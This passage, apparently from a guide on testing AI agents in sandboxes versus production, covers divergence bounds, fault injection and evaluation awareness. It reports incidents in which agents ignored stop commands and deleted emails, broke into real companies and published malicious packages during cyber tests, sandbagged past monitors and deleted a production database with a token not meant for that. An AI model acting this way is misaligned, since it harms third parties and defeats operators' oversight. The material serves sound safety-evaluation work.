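The prediction needs information that the agent didn't have. *R-WoM* adds retrieved material to the world model for this reason, and the shop could supply its database's rules about linked records. For the deletion itself, a rolled-back transaction would show the 9,000 linked orders. Lookahead is more useful for actions that have no preview, such as pressing a button on another company's website. If that button sends money, a person should still approve the payment, however certain the predicted outcome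 seems.

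## How copies differ from production, and how to measure it

A staging server, a replica of Slack and a model that plays an angry customer each leave out part of production. Nobody can list everything a copy leaves out, and most of it doesn't matter. The shop needs to know which differences would change what its agent does, and how often.

### Four kinds of difference

Robotics engineers have worked on this problem for years, because a robot that learned to walk in a simulator may fall over on a real floor. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the robotics approach to language-model agents. It sorts the differences into four categories: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how its surroundings change after each action (the transition), and what counts as doing well (the reward). It defines the gap as the agent's score in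 the simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real environment.

Observations in a test are usually cleaner than in production. The requests have no typos and are mostly in English. In one set of experiments that the paper cites, switching the requests from English to Chinese raised the error rate of a GPT-5 agent from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of a Qwen3-Next-80B agent from 5.5% to 46.5%. The agents often understood the request and picked the right tool but filled in a Chinese value where the tool expected an English one.

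The available actions also differ, because a copy tends to have fewer tools that resemble each other. The shop's test setup might have a single tool for deleting accounts, while the live system also has "deactivate", "archive" and an old deletion tool that nobody removed. A tester can imitate this by adding a second tool with the same name and an empty description.

Transitions in a copy are too smooth because calls succeed at once, whereas in production some time out or return half an answer. Researchers often want the smooth version so that their experiments are repeatable. *DynSTEER* (2026), for example, used local sandboxes to avoid the downtime, changed data formats, delays and rate limits of live services. The shop's agent will meet all four in production.

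Rewards in a copy differ from those in production when the test ignores costs. Suppose the mail service charges a fee for every message after the thousandth. A test that checks only whether 1,240 emails went out gives the agent full marks regardless of the fees.

These categories are a checklist, and some important differences fall under several of them. One is that usually only the agent changes anything in a copy, whereas in the live shop an employee may edit an account while the agent is still thinking about it. *LiveClawBench* (2026) includes tasks with messy starting data and changes during the run, because imitation services tend to leave these out. Permissions can also differ, so an agent that ran as an administrator on the staging server may hit refusals in production that it has never had to handle. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, point out that simpler imitation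 services omit permission inheritance, where a file takes on the sharing settings of its folder. An agent could move a confidential file into a shared folder on such a service and nothing would look wrong.

### An inbox that was too big

A difference in scale caused a well-known failure in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been using the OpenClaw assistant to suggest emails to archive or delete in what she called a "toy inbox", and it worked well for weeks. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to make suggestions but wait for her approval before acting.

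The agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue sends it three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 PM telling it to stop, while it keeps running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were gone, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

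Yue named size as one difference between the two inboxes, calling the real one "too huge". It filled the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. This triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction to wait got lost. Her diagnosis may be incomplete. She had earlier removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but wondered whether she had missed one.

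If her diagnosis is right, an afternoon of testing on an inbox padded to the size of the real one might have exposed the problem. More weeks on the toy inbox wouldn't have helped, because it was too small to trigger compaction. Standard benchmarks wouldn't have caught the problem either. Li and colleagues surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found none that tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions during compaction.

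### How small errors add up

Most differences are smaller than a lost instruction, but they can add up. A copy that responds correctly 99% of the time may still give an agent at least one wrong response over fifty steps. Probability theory gives an upper bound on the harm such errors can do.

When an agent does the same task in production and in the copy, each step has an outcome, meaning the response to the agent's call plus any change in the system's state. Outcomes can be partly random, so each environment has a distribution of outcomes. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If production times out on 1% of calls and the copy never does, but they are otherwise the same, the distance is 1%.

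Now suppose that this distance is at most *e* after every history that the agent could reach. The argument takes three steps:

1. If two distributions are at distance *d*, there is a way to draw one outcome from each so that the two are identical with probability 1 − *d*. In the example, one random number can decide both outcomes, and they differ only when production times out.
2. As long as the runs have been identical, the agent has the same input in both, so it can make the same choice in both. The next outcomes then match with probability at least 1 − *e*.
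3. All *H* outcomes therefore match with probability at least (1 − *e*)<sup>*H*</sup>.

This gives the bound:

P(the runs diverge within *H* steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*H*</sup> ≤ *He*

With *e* = 1% and *H* = 50, the first expression is about 39% and the simpler one is 50%. Two actual runs would diverge more often, since agents vary from run to run even in the same environment. The bound covers only the extra difference that the copy causes, so no event can be more than about 39 percentage points more likely in production than in the copy. If the agent emails the wrong person in 2% of its runs on the copy, it could still do so in up to about 41% of its runs in production. To lower the bound to 5% over fifty steps, the shop would need an *e* of about 0.1%.

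The calculation assumes that both runs use the same model, settings, instructions and starting data, and that testers have counted changes the agent can't see, such as an account that stays open after a "closed" message. A clue that the agent is in a test also counts as a difference. If *e* is only an average over the histories that the agent visits in one of the two systems, the bound *He* still holds, but the tighter one may not.

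The bound is often far too pessimistic. An agent that gets a time-out and retries may end up where it would have been without the time-out, but the calculation treats the runs as different from then on. It also assumes that every step has the largest error. If only three of the fifty steps use the unreliable mail service and the rest match production, adding up the error at each step gives a bound of 3%.

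The bound can also be too optimistic if the agent reaches states that nobody compared. Suppose the shop has checked its simulated mail service one message at a time. The resulting *e* doesn't cover the thousand-and-first message in an hour, when the real service might block the account. If 20% of runs on the copy reach such an unchecked state, the shop has to add 20 percentage points to the bound.

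### Do realistic tests find more unsafe behavior?

Li and colleagues also sorted their 40 benchmarks by environment. Thirty-four used sandboxes, where agents call isolated and often synthetic tools. Four ran in containers, and one used live websites. The last was ToolEmu, in which a model makes up the responses.

Agents behaved unsafely more often in the more realistic environments. In OpenAgentSafety, agents worked in containers with a real command line, browser and messaging app. They behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks that had a safety risk, even when the request was harmless. The figure for ToolEmu was 23.9%. One possible reason is that agents in simple environments look safe because they fail to carry out the harmful action. This has been called "security by incompetence" in work on another benchmark.

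Comparing ToolEmu with OpenAgentSafety can't show how much realism matters, because the benchmarks also used different tasks, models and scoring. The ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent in that study, while the OpenAgentSafety range counts only tasks where something could go wrong. Those two choices would create a gap between the figures even if realism had no effect.

The survey team also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found no agreement among the resulting safety rankings. Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results. Grok 4.20 did worst on a test of harmful requests, with an unsafe rate of 74%, and best on AgentDojo, where planted instructions succeeded 40% of the time.

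This is a good reason not to rely on a single safety score, but it too is weak evidence about realism. The four benchmarks cover three different risks, so there was no strong reason to expect them to rank the models the same way. On one of them, ten of the 12 models scored exactly zero, so it barely separates them. The AgentDojo results also look odd, because attacks supposedly succeeded every time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whereas GPT-5.2 followed none of the planted instructions in Shavit's small pilot. The survey team thinks that capable models follow injected instructions along with all the others. A scoring mistake seems at least as likely, and it would change the value of *W*.

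### A sandbox that failed silently

Sometimes the test environment is simply broken, and its wrong answers look like ordinary ones. For *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) invented a Hong Kong asset manager with 415 contacts and six simulated tools. The agent had to email quarterly updates to eligible clients while a manager pressed it to reach more people. During the pilot, the sandbox went wrong in four ways without raising an error:

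| What the agent did | What it got back | What it would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Used search syntax that the sandbox didn't support | An empty list | Nobody matches |
| Misspelled a field name in a filter | The whole database | Everyone on the list passed the filter |
| Looked up a client's portfolio | The same plausible figures for every client | The figures are right |
| Widened its search | The 50 most compliant records, because of the storage order | The wider group is eligible too |

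The fourth fault was the worst for this study, which was meant to test whether the agent would contact ineligible people. The sandbox made those people unreachable, so any agent would have looked well behaved. No failing test revealed the fault. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, then invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45. Fifteen scripted checks must now pass before any run.

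The analysis had its own errors. A summary table left out one of the rules, so a breach that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as a row of zeros. At first, the count of people contacted included emails that a safeguard had blocked, which reversed the result of one experiment.

After the repairs, the study showed how much the data and instructions matter. In one version of the contact list, dropping the rule about professional investors widened the pool from 14 people to 94, and the agent dropped that rule and kept the one about marketing consent. In another version, dropping the investor rule widened the pool only from 8 to 19, and the agent dropped the consent rule in all 15 runs. The instructions made an even bigger difference. Under the same pressure, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated the rules and in 13 of 15 when they didn't. A team that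 tests an agent with carefully written instructions and then deploys it with a one-line request hasn't tested the setup it deploys.

These runs come from one invented firm and almost entirely from one model, and Voroshilov has a commercial interest in AI governance advice. The sandbox failures are probably the most reliable part, since they are embarrassing to report and easy to imagine happening elsewhere.

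### Replaying recorded calls

The most direct way to measure fidelity is to send real calls to the copy. *MCP-Persona* did this with its replica of Lark, restoring the earlier data before each call, but compared only whether the call succeeded. The shop should also compare the full response and the resulting change in the data. The comparison can ignore harmless differences, such as new ID numbers, but dates need more care because the agent uses them to decide who is inactive.

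*ClawsBench* built imitations of Gmail, Slack, and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, then checked them against 169 request–response pairs recorded from real accounts, comparing the fields in each response, the type of each value and the side effects of changes. It fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug found this way and documented 65 quirks of the real services. The Gmail imitation has 62 functions but only 33 recorded pairs, so at least 29 functions had no recording of their own.

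The number of calls needed depends on the error rate the shop can accept. If 300 randomly chosen calls all match, the true mismatch rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 matching calls. These estimates apply only to calls like the recorded ones, and an agent may well make calls that no employee ever made.

It makes sense to replay calls in two ways. Replaying them one at a time shows where the copy is wrong, and replaying a whole day's calls in order, without restoring the data in between, shows whether small errors build up.

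### Running matched tasks

Replay tests the copy but not how the agent reacts to it. Testing the reaction requires running the same agent on the same tasks in both the copy and production, as in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated customers. *UniACE* (2026) makes such comparisons easier for web tasks because its framework can run the tasks on either live or saved pages.

The shop can safely run lookup tasks on the live database with a read-only login. For deletions and emails, it could create a few dummy customers on the live site with staff email addresses. It should repeat each task and compare production runs with each other as well as with runs on the copy, because an agent's results vary even when its environment hasn't changed.

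Small gaps take many runs to detect. If the agent succeeds in 80% of runs on the copy and 70% in production, the shop would need about 290 runs in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 runs in each, the margin of error on the difference is about 27 points. A small business would probably learn more by reading the 40 transcripts and looking for the first step where the agent behaved differently. Success rates can also match because two differences cancel out, such as cleaner data and slower tools in the copy.

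Not every task needs a live run. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a system for operating phones, uses coded sandboxes for tasks with well-defined, repeatable changes and reserves real phones for tasks that depend on how a live device or service behaves. For the shop, this would mean testing account deletion on a database branch and using its few live tests for the mail service.

### Injecting faults

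If the copy fails less often than production, testers can make it fail on purpose. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) runs an agent with its real tools and records every response, then runs it again on the recording with one response changed, perhaps to a time-out or an outdated value. When 36 scenarios were repeated with no further changes, the agents passed and failed the same ones, so a new failure most likely comes from the changed response.

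The researchers tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of fault. The agents coped well with tool failures they could see, such as time-outs and refused permissions, passing on average between 8.6 and 10 of the ten scenarios for each kind. For bad data, the averages were between 4.2 and 5.2. In one scenario, the user wanted India's latest population and the tool returned the 2011 census. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current, although the tool's response included the year. Automatic retries helped the weakest agent pass every time-out scenario but couldn't help with outdated data, since a retry returns the same wrong value. The researchers wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and describe these findings as a hypothesis.

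In AgentCheck, once the agent departs from the recording, its new calls go to the real tools. If an injected error led the shop's agent to try a different deletion command, that command would run, so the tools should belong to a copy of production.

The choice of faults affects how robust an agent looks. In the test protocol of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 90% of injected faults are time-outs, server errors, rate limits or network failures. The rest are incomplete, malformed or empty responses, and no fault is a believable wrong value. If the AgentCheck results hold up, this mix mostly tests agents on faults they already handle well.

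How long a fault lasts also matters. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent faults from those that pass by themselves and those that come and go in bursts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also records whether a retry can help. A retry helps with a slow response but not with a suspended account, which is the fault the shop should worry about when it sends 1,240 emails. Testers also have to choose a fault rate. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), the rate applies to each step that can fail, so at 10% a task with twenty such steps has an 88% chance of at least one fault.

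Injecting a fault also tests an agent only if the fault takes effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) removed a tool in some trials and changed its expected input in others. These faults took effect in only 71% and 74% of those trials, respectively, because they depended on the agent calling that tool. The researchers excluded trials in which the fault did not take effect, which left 1,694 of 1,920. Counting the excluded trials as successes would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

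### Probing for silent errors

Recorded calls mostly show the copy's behavior on sensible requests, so someone should also send it bad ones. For the shop, useful probes would be to:

- search with a misspelled field name, which should produce an error and not a full list;
- look up two customers with different orders and check that the results differ;
- plant an account that the agent must not delete and confirm that a careless search finds it;
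- delete that account by hand and confirm that the scoring program reports a violation.

The last two matter most, because they check that the agent could fail the test and that someone would notice. The test software also needs checking. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales tax, reports that a whole set of time-out tests had to be redone because the software that forced the time-outs was defective.

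### The objection that sandboxes lack realism

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that controlled and live tests answer different questions. This is their reply to the objection that sandboxes leave out too much of the real world. They compare controlled tests to wind tunnels, where engineers put two wings in the same airflow to find out which is better under those conditions. The engineers don't treat the result as a guarantee about conditions they haven't tested.

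Two web research benchmarks show the trade-off between realistic and controlled tests. In BrowseComp, agents search the live web, so one may fail because a page has disappeared. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed set of documents, which makes it easier to tell whether a wrong answer is the agent's fault but leaves out the changing web that users face.

This seems right for choosing between two models. If the shop tried one on a quiet Sunday and the other during a sale, the results would reflect the day as much as the models. The reply is weaker when the shop asks whether its chosen agent is ready to delete real accounts, because that question is about production. Zhu and colleagues focus mainly on comparing agents and say that extending their argument to safety tests needs more study.

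They do describe a test that falls between the two, in which the agent stays the same and testers vary its surroundings in planned ways. The shop could rerun the clean-up with ten times as many accounts, then with a slow mail service, then with an employee editing the same records. If the agent starts choosing different accounts when the database gets bigger, the shop knows which difference from production to fix first.

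## How an agent's belief that it is being tested affects the result

A copy can match production in every response and still mislead operators if the agent works out that it is using a copy. Suppose the shop's agent notices that every customer on the staging server has the same creation date. It may conclude that it is being tested, ask the manager what "inactive" means, and delete nothing until it gets an answer. On the live database, where nothing looks odd, it may skip the question and delete 1,240 accounts, in which case the test would have made it look more careful than it is.

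An agent can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, and may then do harm it would otherwise avoid. If someone has left a working mail password on the staging server, the agent might email all 1,240 customers because it assumes the mail service is fake.

Researchers call a model's belief that it is in a test "evaluation awareness", whether or not the belief is correct.

### Measuring the belief

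The easiest way to look for evaluation awareness is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they act. A second model can search thousands of these texts for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found that models covertly broke rules less often when they were aware of the test, so at least some good results overstated how well the models behave when they are unaware of being tested.

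OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a broader term, "verbalized metagaming", for any written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. The distinction is useful because the result still holds if the shop's agent writes "this looks like a test" and then does what it would have done anyway.

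A chain of thought shows only what the model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. A newer model that mentions tests less often may be less aware of them, or may just write about them less. OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can show, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that the problem may be more common than the company believes.

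A better method is to change the model's belief and see whether its behavior changes too. Researchers cut off the record of a run just before an important decision, edit the last tool result to make the system look more clearly real or more clearly fake, and let the model continue many times from each version. If the model does more harm when the system looks fake, a test it can recognize will overstate the danger, and if it does less, the test will understate it.

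These replays also have weaknesses. The model's context still includes everything it did before the cut, so it may continue the same course of action. In longer replays, another model has to simulate the tool results.

Researchers can also stop a run and ask the model what it believes, but the answer depends on how they ask. In Anthropic's replays of one run by Claude Mythos 5, the model acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers. The figure rose to 27% when the question included a promise that the operators wouldn't read the answer.

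### Three break-ins during tests

Mythos 5 was one of three models involved in incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026. OpenAI had just reported that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, so Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations.

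All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, the agent was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. The instructions didn't limit where the agent could search. Anthropic had left off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as it usually does when measuring what a model can do.

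The three models responded differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 got nowhere with its practice target and found a real company with almost the same name. It broke in during four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four it eventually recognized that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped for that reason.
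- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
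- An internal research model could no longer reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and it stopped.

Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this reading, the models did what the exercise asked while mistaken about where they were. The company noted that the newest model had behaved best, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different task and saw different evidence, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

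### Did the models really believe it?

In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis and withdrew part of this interpretation. It said it shouldn't have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into someone else's machine. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

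To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real, the researchers showed separate copies of it each tool result from the PyPI run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified the system as real for only 1% of its actions. Its reasoning treated the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and didn't address whether the system was real in the rest. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

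Part of that gap arose because the copies saw each result without the earlier context, including the instruction that falsely ruled out internet access. A model that trusts that instruction has a reason to read ambiguous evidence differently. But that trust is a poor excuse once the model is looking for money to buy a phone number so it can register an email account, which Mythos 5 also did.

The replays are harder to explain away. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said so, or at least allowed for it, rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went outside its sandbox about as often as before. They made similar changes to the Opus 4.7 run:

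| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the systems were real | Went outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before its next step | Stopped 90% of the time |
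| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the target 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the company's system prohibiting access | Acted against it 23% of the time, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | Never acted against it |

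Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more proof made no difference. It was wrong about having permission. When the researchers asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that no one had.

Only the internal research model behaved as one would expect from the July account. It never stopped its attack when the researchers replaced the real company name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they wrote into its reasoning that the company was real. But in unmodified replays that began where it had originally stopped, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Its good behavior in the July account may therefore have been partly luck, although each replay covered at most ten further actions, so it might have stopped later.

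A false belief about the setting therefore explains some of what happened, but it explains the least in the most serious case. Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation also misled one of Anthropic's monitors for reckless behavior, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. An operator who reads an agent's explanations to decide whether its actions are harmless could be misled in the same way.

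All of this is Anthropic's analysis of its own models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and employees, initially for eight weeks. In October, METR also published a separate paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review is no substitute for the investigation, because it was based only on the August risk report and Anthropic could veto its publication.

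### What a simulated attack rate means

Nobody can responsibly repeat incidents like these on the real internet to see how often they happen, so researchers simulate them. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model worked on difficult cybersecurity challenges in which it seemed to have internet access by chance. Other models produced all the tool results, so the attacks could not reach anyone.

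The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. The models made them without being asked, and AISI had turned off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. AISI says Astra makes such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

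This doesn't mean that Astra would attack someone in 29.2% of ordinary tasks, most of which involve no hacking and no impossible goal. Even for the same challenges on the real internet, the rate depends on what the model believes. If *F* means that it thinks the setting is fake and *R* that it thinks the setting is real, then:

P(attack) = P(*F*) × P(attack | *F*) + P(*R*) × P(attack | *R*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model thinks the setting is fake in 70% of simulated runs, and that it attacks in 40% of those runs and 4% of the others. It then attacks in 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.04 = 29.2% of simulated runs. If it thought the setting was fake in only 5% of runs on the real internet, it would attack in 5.8% of them. But a model that attacks in 29.2% of runs whatever it believes would get the same score in the simulation and attack about five times as often on the real internet.

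There is evidence that an agent's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior, and also evidence that the belief matters little. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those cases, it had claimed that the systems, or at least the people, were fake. The behavior is less alarming because the claim was correct and the automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behavior. But the PyPI replays showed that a model can state such a belief without its actions depending much on it.

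An earlier accident at AISI suggests the same. In July, AISI ran seven models through simulated networks with internet access deliberately turned on, and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

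In its technical report, which Willison quotes, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognized that it was acting against real people. AISI later investigated this with replays. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model kept going even after AISI told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, though it often acknowledged the risk first. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

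Comparing Astra's and Sol's attack rates is more informative than either rate alone, as long as both models faced the same challenges. The comparison could still mislead if Astra is better at spotting a simulation and attacks more often for that reason. Splitting the runs by what each model said about its setting would help check for this, but replaying them with the model's belief changed would be a better test.

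### Making the test harder to recognize

If an agent can't tell a test from production, its beliefs about which one it is in can't make the results differ, but such a test is difficult to build. In April 2026, AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI had already tried to remove identifying clues. Anthropic points out that simulated people can also reveal a test, because their messages read as if a language model wrote them.

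Making a test look real may be easier in some settings than others. The summary site Nexairi Mentis describes an AISI test of coding assistants in a simulated AI lab, where the models couldn't reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use. For the shop, the easiest improvement is probably to reuse real requests that staff have already handled, including their typos and missing details.

Realistic tests can also make it harder for an agent to recognize a real system. Designers of hacking exercises deliberately make practice targets look like real companies, so, as Anthropic notes, a realistic target is not clear evidence that the agent has left the exercise. An agent that has learned to expect convincing fakes could mistake a real system for one if the test environment is not fully isolated. Clearly labeling practice targets as tests would help the agent tell the difference, but it would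 also let the agent behave well only when it is being tested.

### What to tell the agent

Operators can avoid much of this conflict by telling the agent what it may touch, without saying what is real. The shop's instructions might be: "You may change accounts in this database. Don't contact anyone or change any other system. If you can reach another system, stop and report it." The same wording works on the staging server and in production, so it doesn't reveal the test. It also applies whether or not the agent thinks the other systems are fake.

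The Opus 4.7 replays support this, since information about permission changed its behavior and information about realism didn't. But AISI's July accident shows that instructions aren't always enough. According to OpenAI, the prompt in that test named the networks that were in scope and several systems that weren't. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* adds that in AISI's simulated test, Astra still went out of scope in a minority of cases when the scope was explicit. The effect of a reminder also fades quickly, as it did with Mythos 5 after three turns. Operators therefore still need a network boundary that the agent can't cross, and they should test it before telling the agent about it. Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access was probably worse than saying nothing, because it gave the models a reason to dismiss what they saw.

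Agents also need a way to give up. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When replayed from the point where its target disappeared, the model always quit within four turns. When replayed from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time, so the offer works better before the agent has committed to another plan.

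Developers can also train models to behave as though their actions may have real effects. Current training may do the opposite, because so much of it takes place in simulations that a model is usually right to guess that a situation is fake. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest acts on these grounds in about 0.025% of its training episodes, mostly in faulty tasks where the intended solution was unavailable. The rate fell during training, so it isn't clear that training taught the model to do this.

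One remedy is to train the model on tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks. Its median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anthropic had removed early versions of these tasks from the released model's training, partly out of concern that they made it lazy, and now considers removing them a mistake.

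Newer models seem to behave better, at least in simulations. In the simulated capture-the-flag tests, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Every harmful run by the newer models included a statement that the environment was fake.

The shop can't retrain its agent, but it can check whether signs of a staging environment change the agent's behavior. It could run the clean-up on a sealed copy with no working mail password, several times with "staging" in the server and database names and several times without it. If the agent asks about phone orders only when it sees the word "staging", the manager shouldn't count on it to ask in production.

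## When actions meant for a test environment hit production

Running the clean-up on a copy is safe only if the copy is isolated from production. Most staging environments share something with production, because sharing is cheaper and someone has to move finished changes from staging to production. An agent's action can reach production through any shared part, even if the agent treats its environment as the copy.

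### What staging and production share

Effects usually cross through one of these:

- **Credentials.** These are the passwords, keys and tokens that identify a program to a service. If the same token works in both environments, only the agent's choice of target keeps its calls in staging.
- **Storage.** A live database may sit on the same disk as a test database, or as its own backups. Deleting the disk removes everything on it.
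- **Network routes.** If the shop's staging server can connect to the live database or the mail service, so can an agent that runs there.
- **Names.** Both environments probably have a table called "customers", and a tool will act on whichever database its settings point to.
- **State files.** Some tools keep a record of the real objects they manage. With the wrong record, a correct command acts on the wrong objects.

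One working barrier is often enough to prevent damage. If the shop's agent mistakenly sends a deletion to the live database but has only the staging password, it gets a login error and no customer loses an account.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account about 30 hours later. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes roughly these steps:

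1. While doing a routine task in staging, the agent ran into login details that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains.
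4. The token also had the power to delete volumes, which Crane hadn't known. The agent sent one request, and Railway's API, the interface that lets programs give it commands, carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live data and its backups, so PocketOS lost both. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

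The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, which may be wrong. The deletion itself is well supported. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms the request, the token and the lack of any delay.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token had full power and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but admits that its website didn't make the right choice obvious. Whichever account is right, the token's owner didn't know what it could do.

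Early reports of the recovery were also bleaker than later ones. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its data from recent months, which fits what Crane knew when he wrote his post. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back.

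Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. When a person deleted a volume on its website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, but API deletions took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support site, an employee explains this gap to another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to API deletions and backups.

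### Three other deletions

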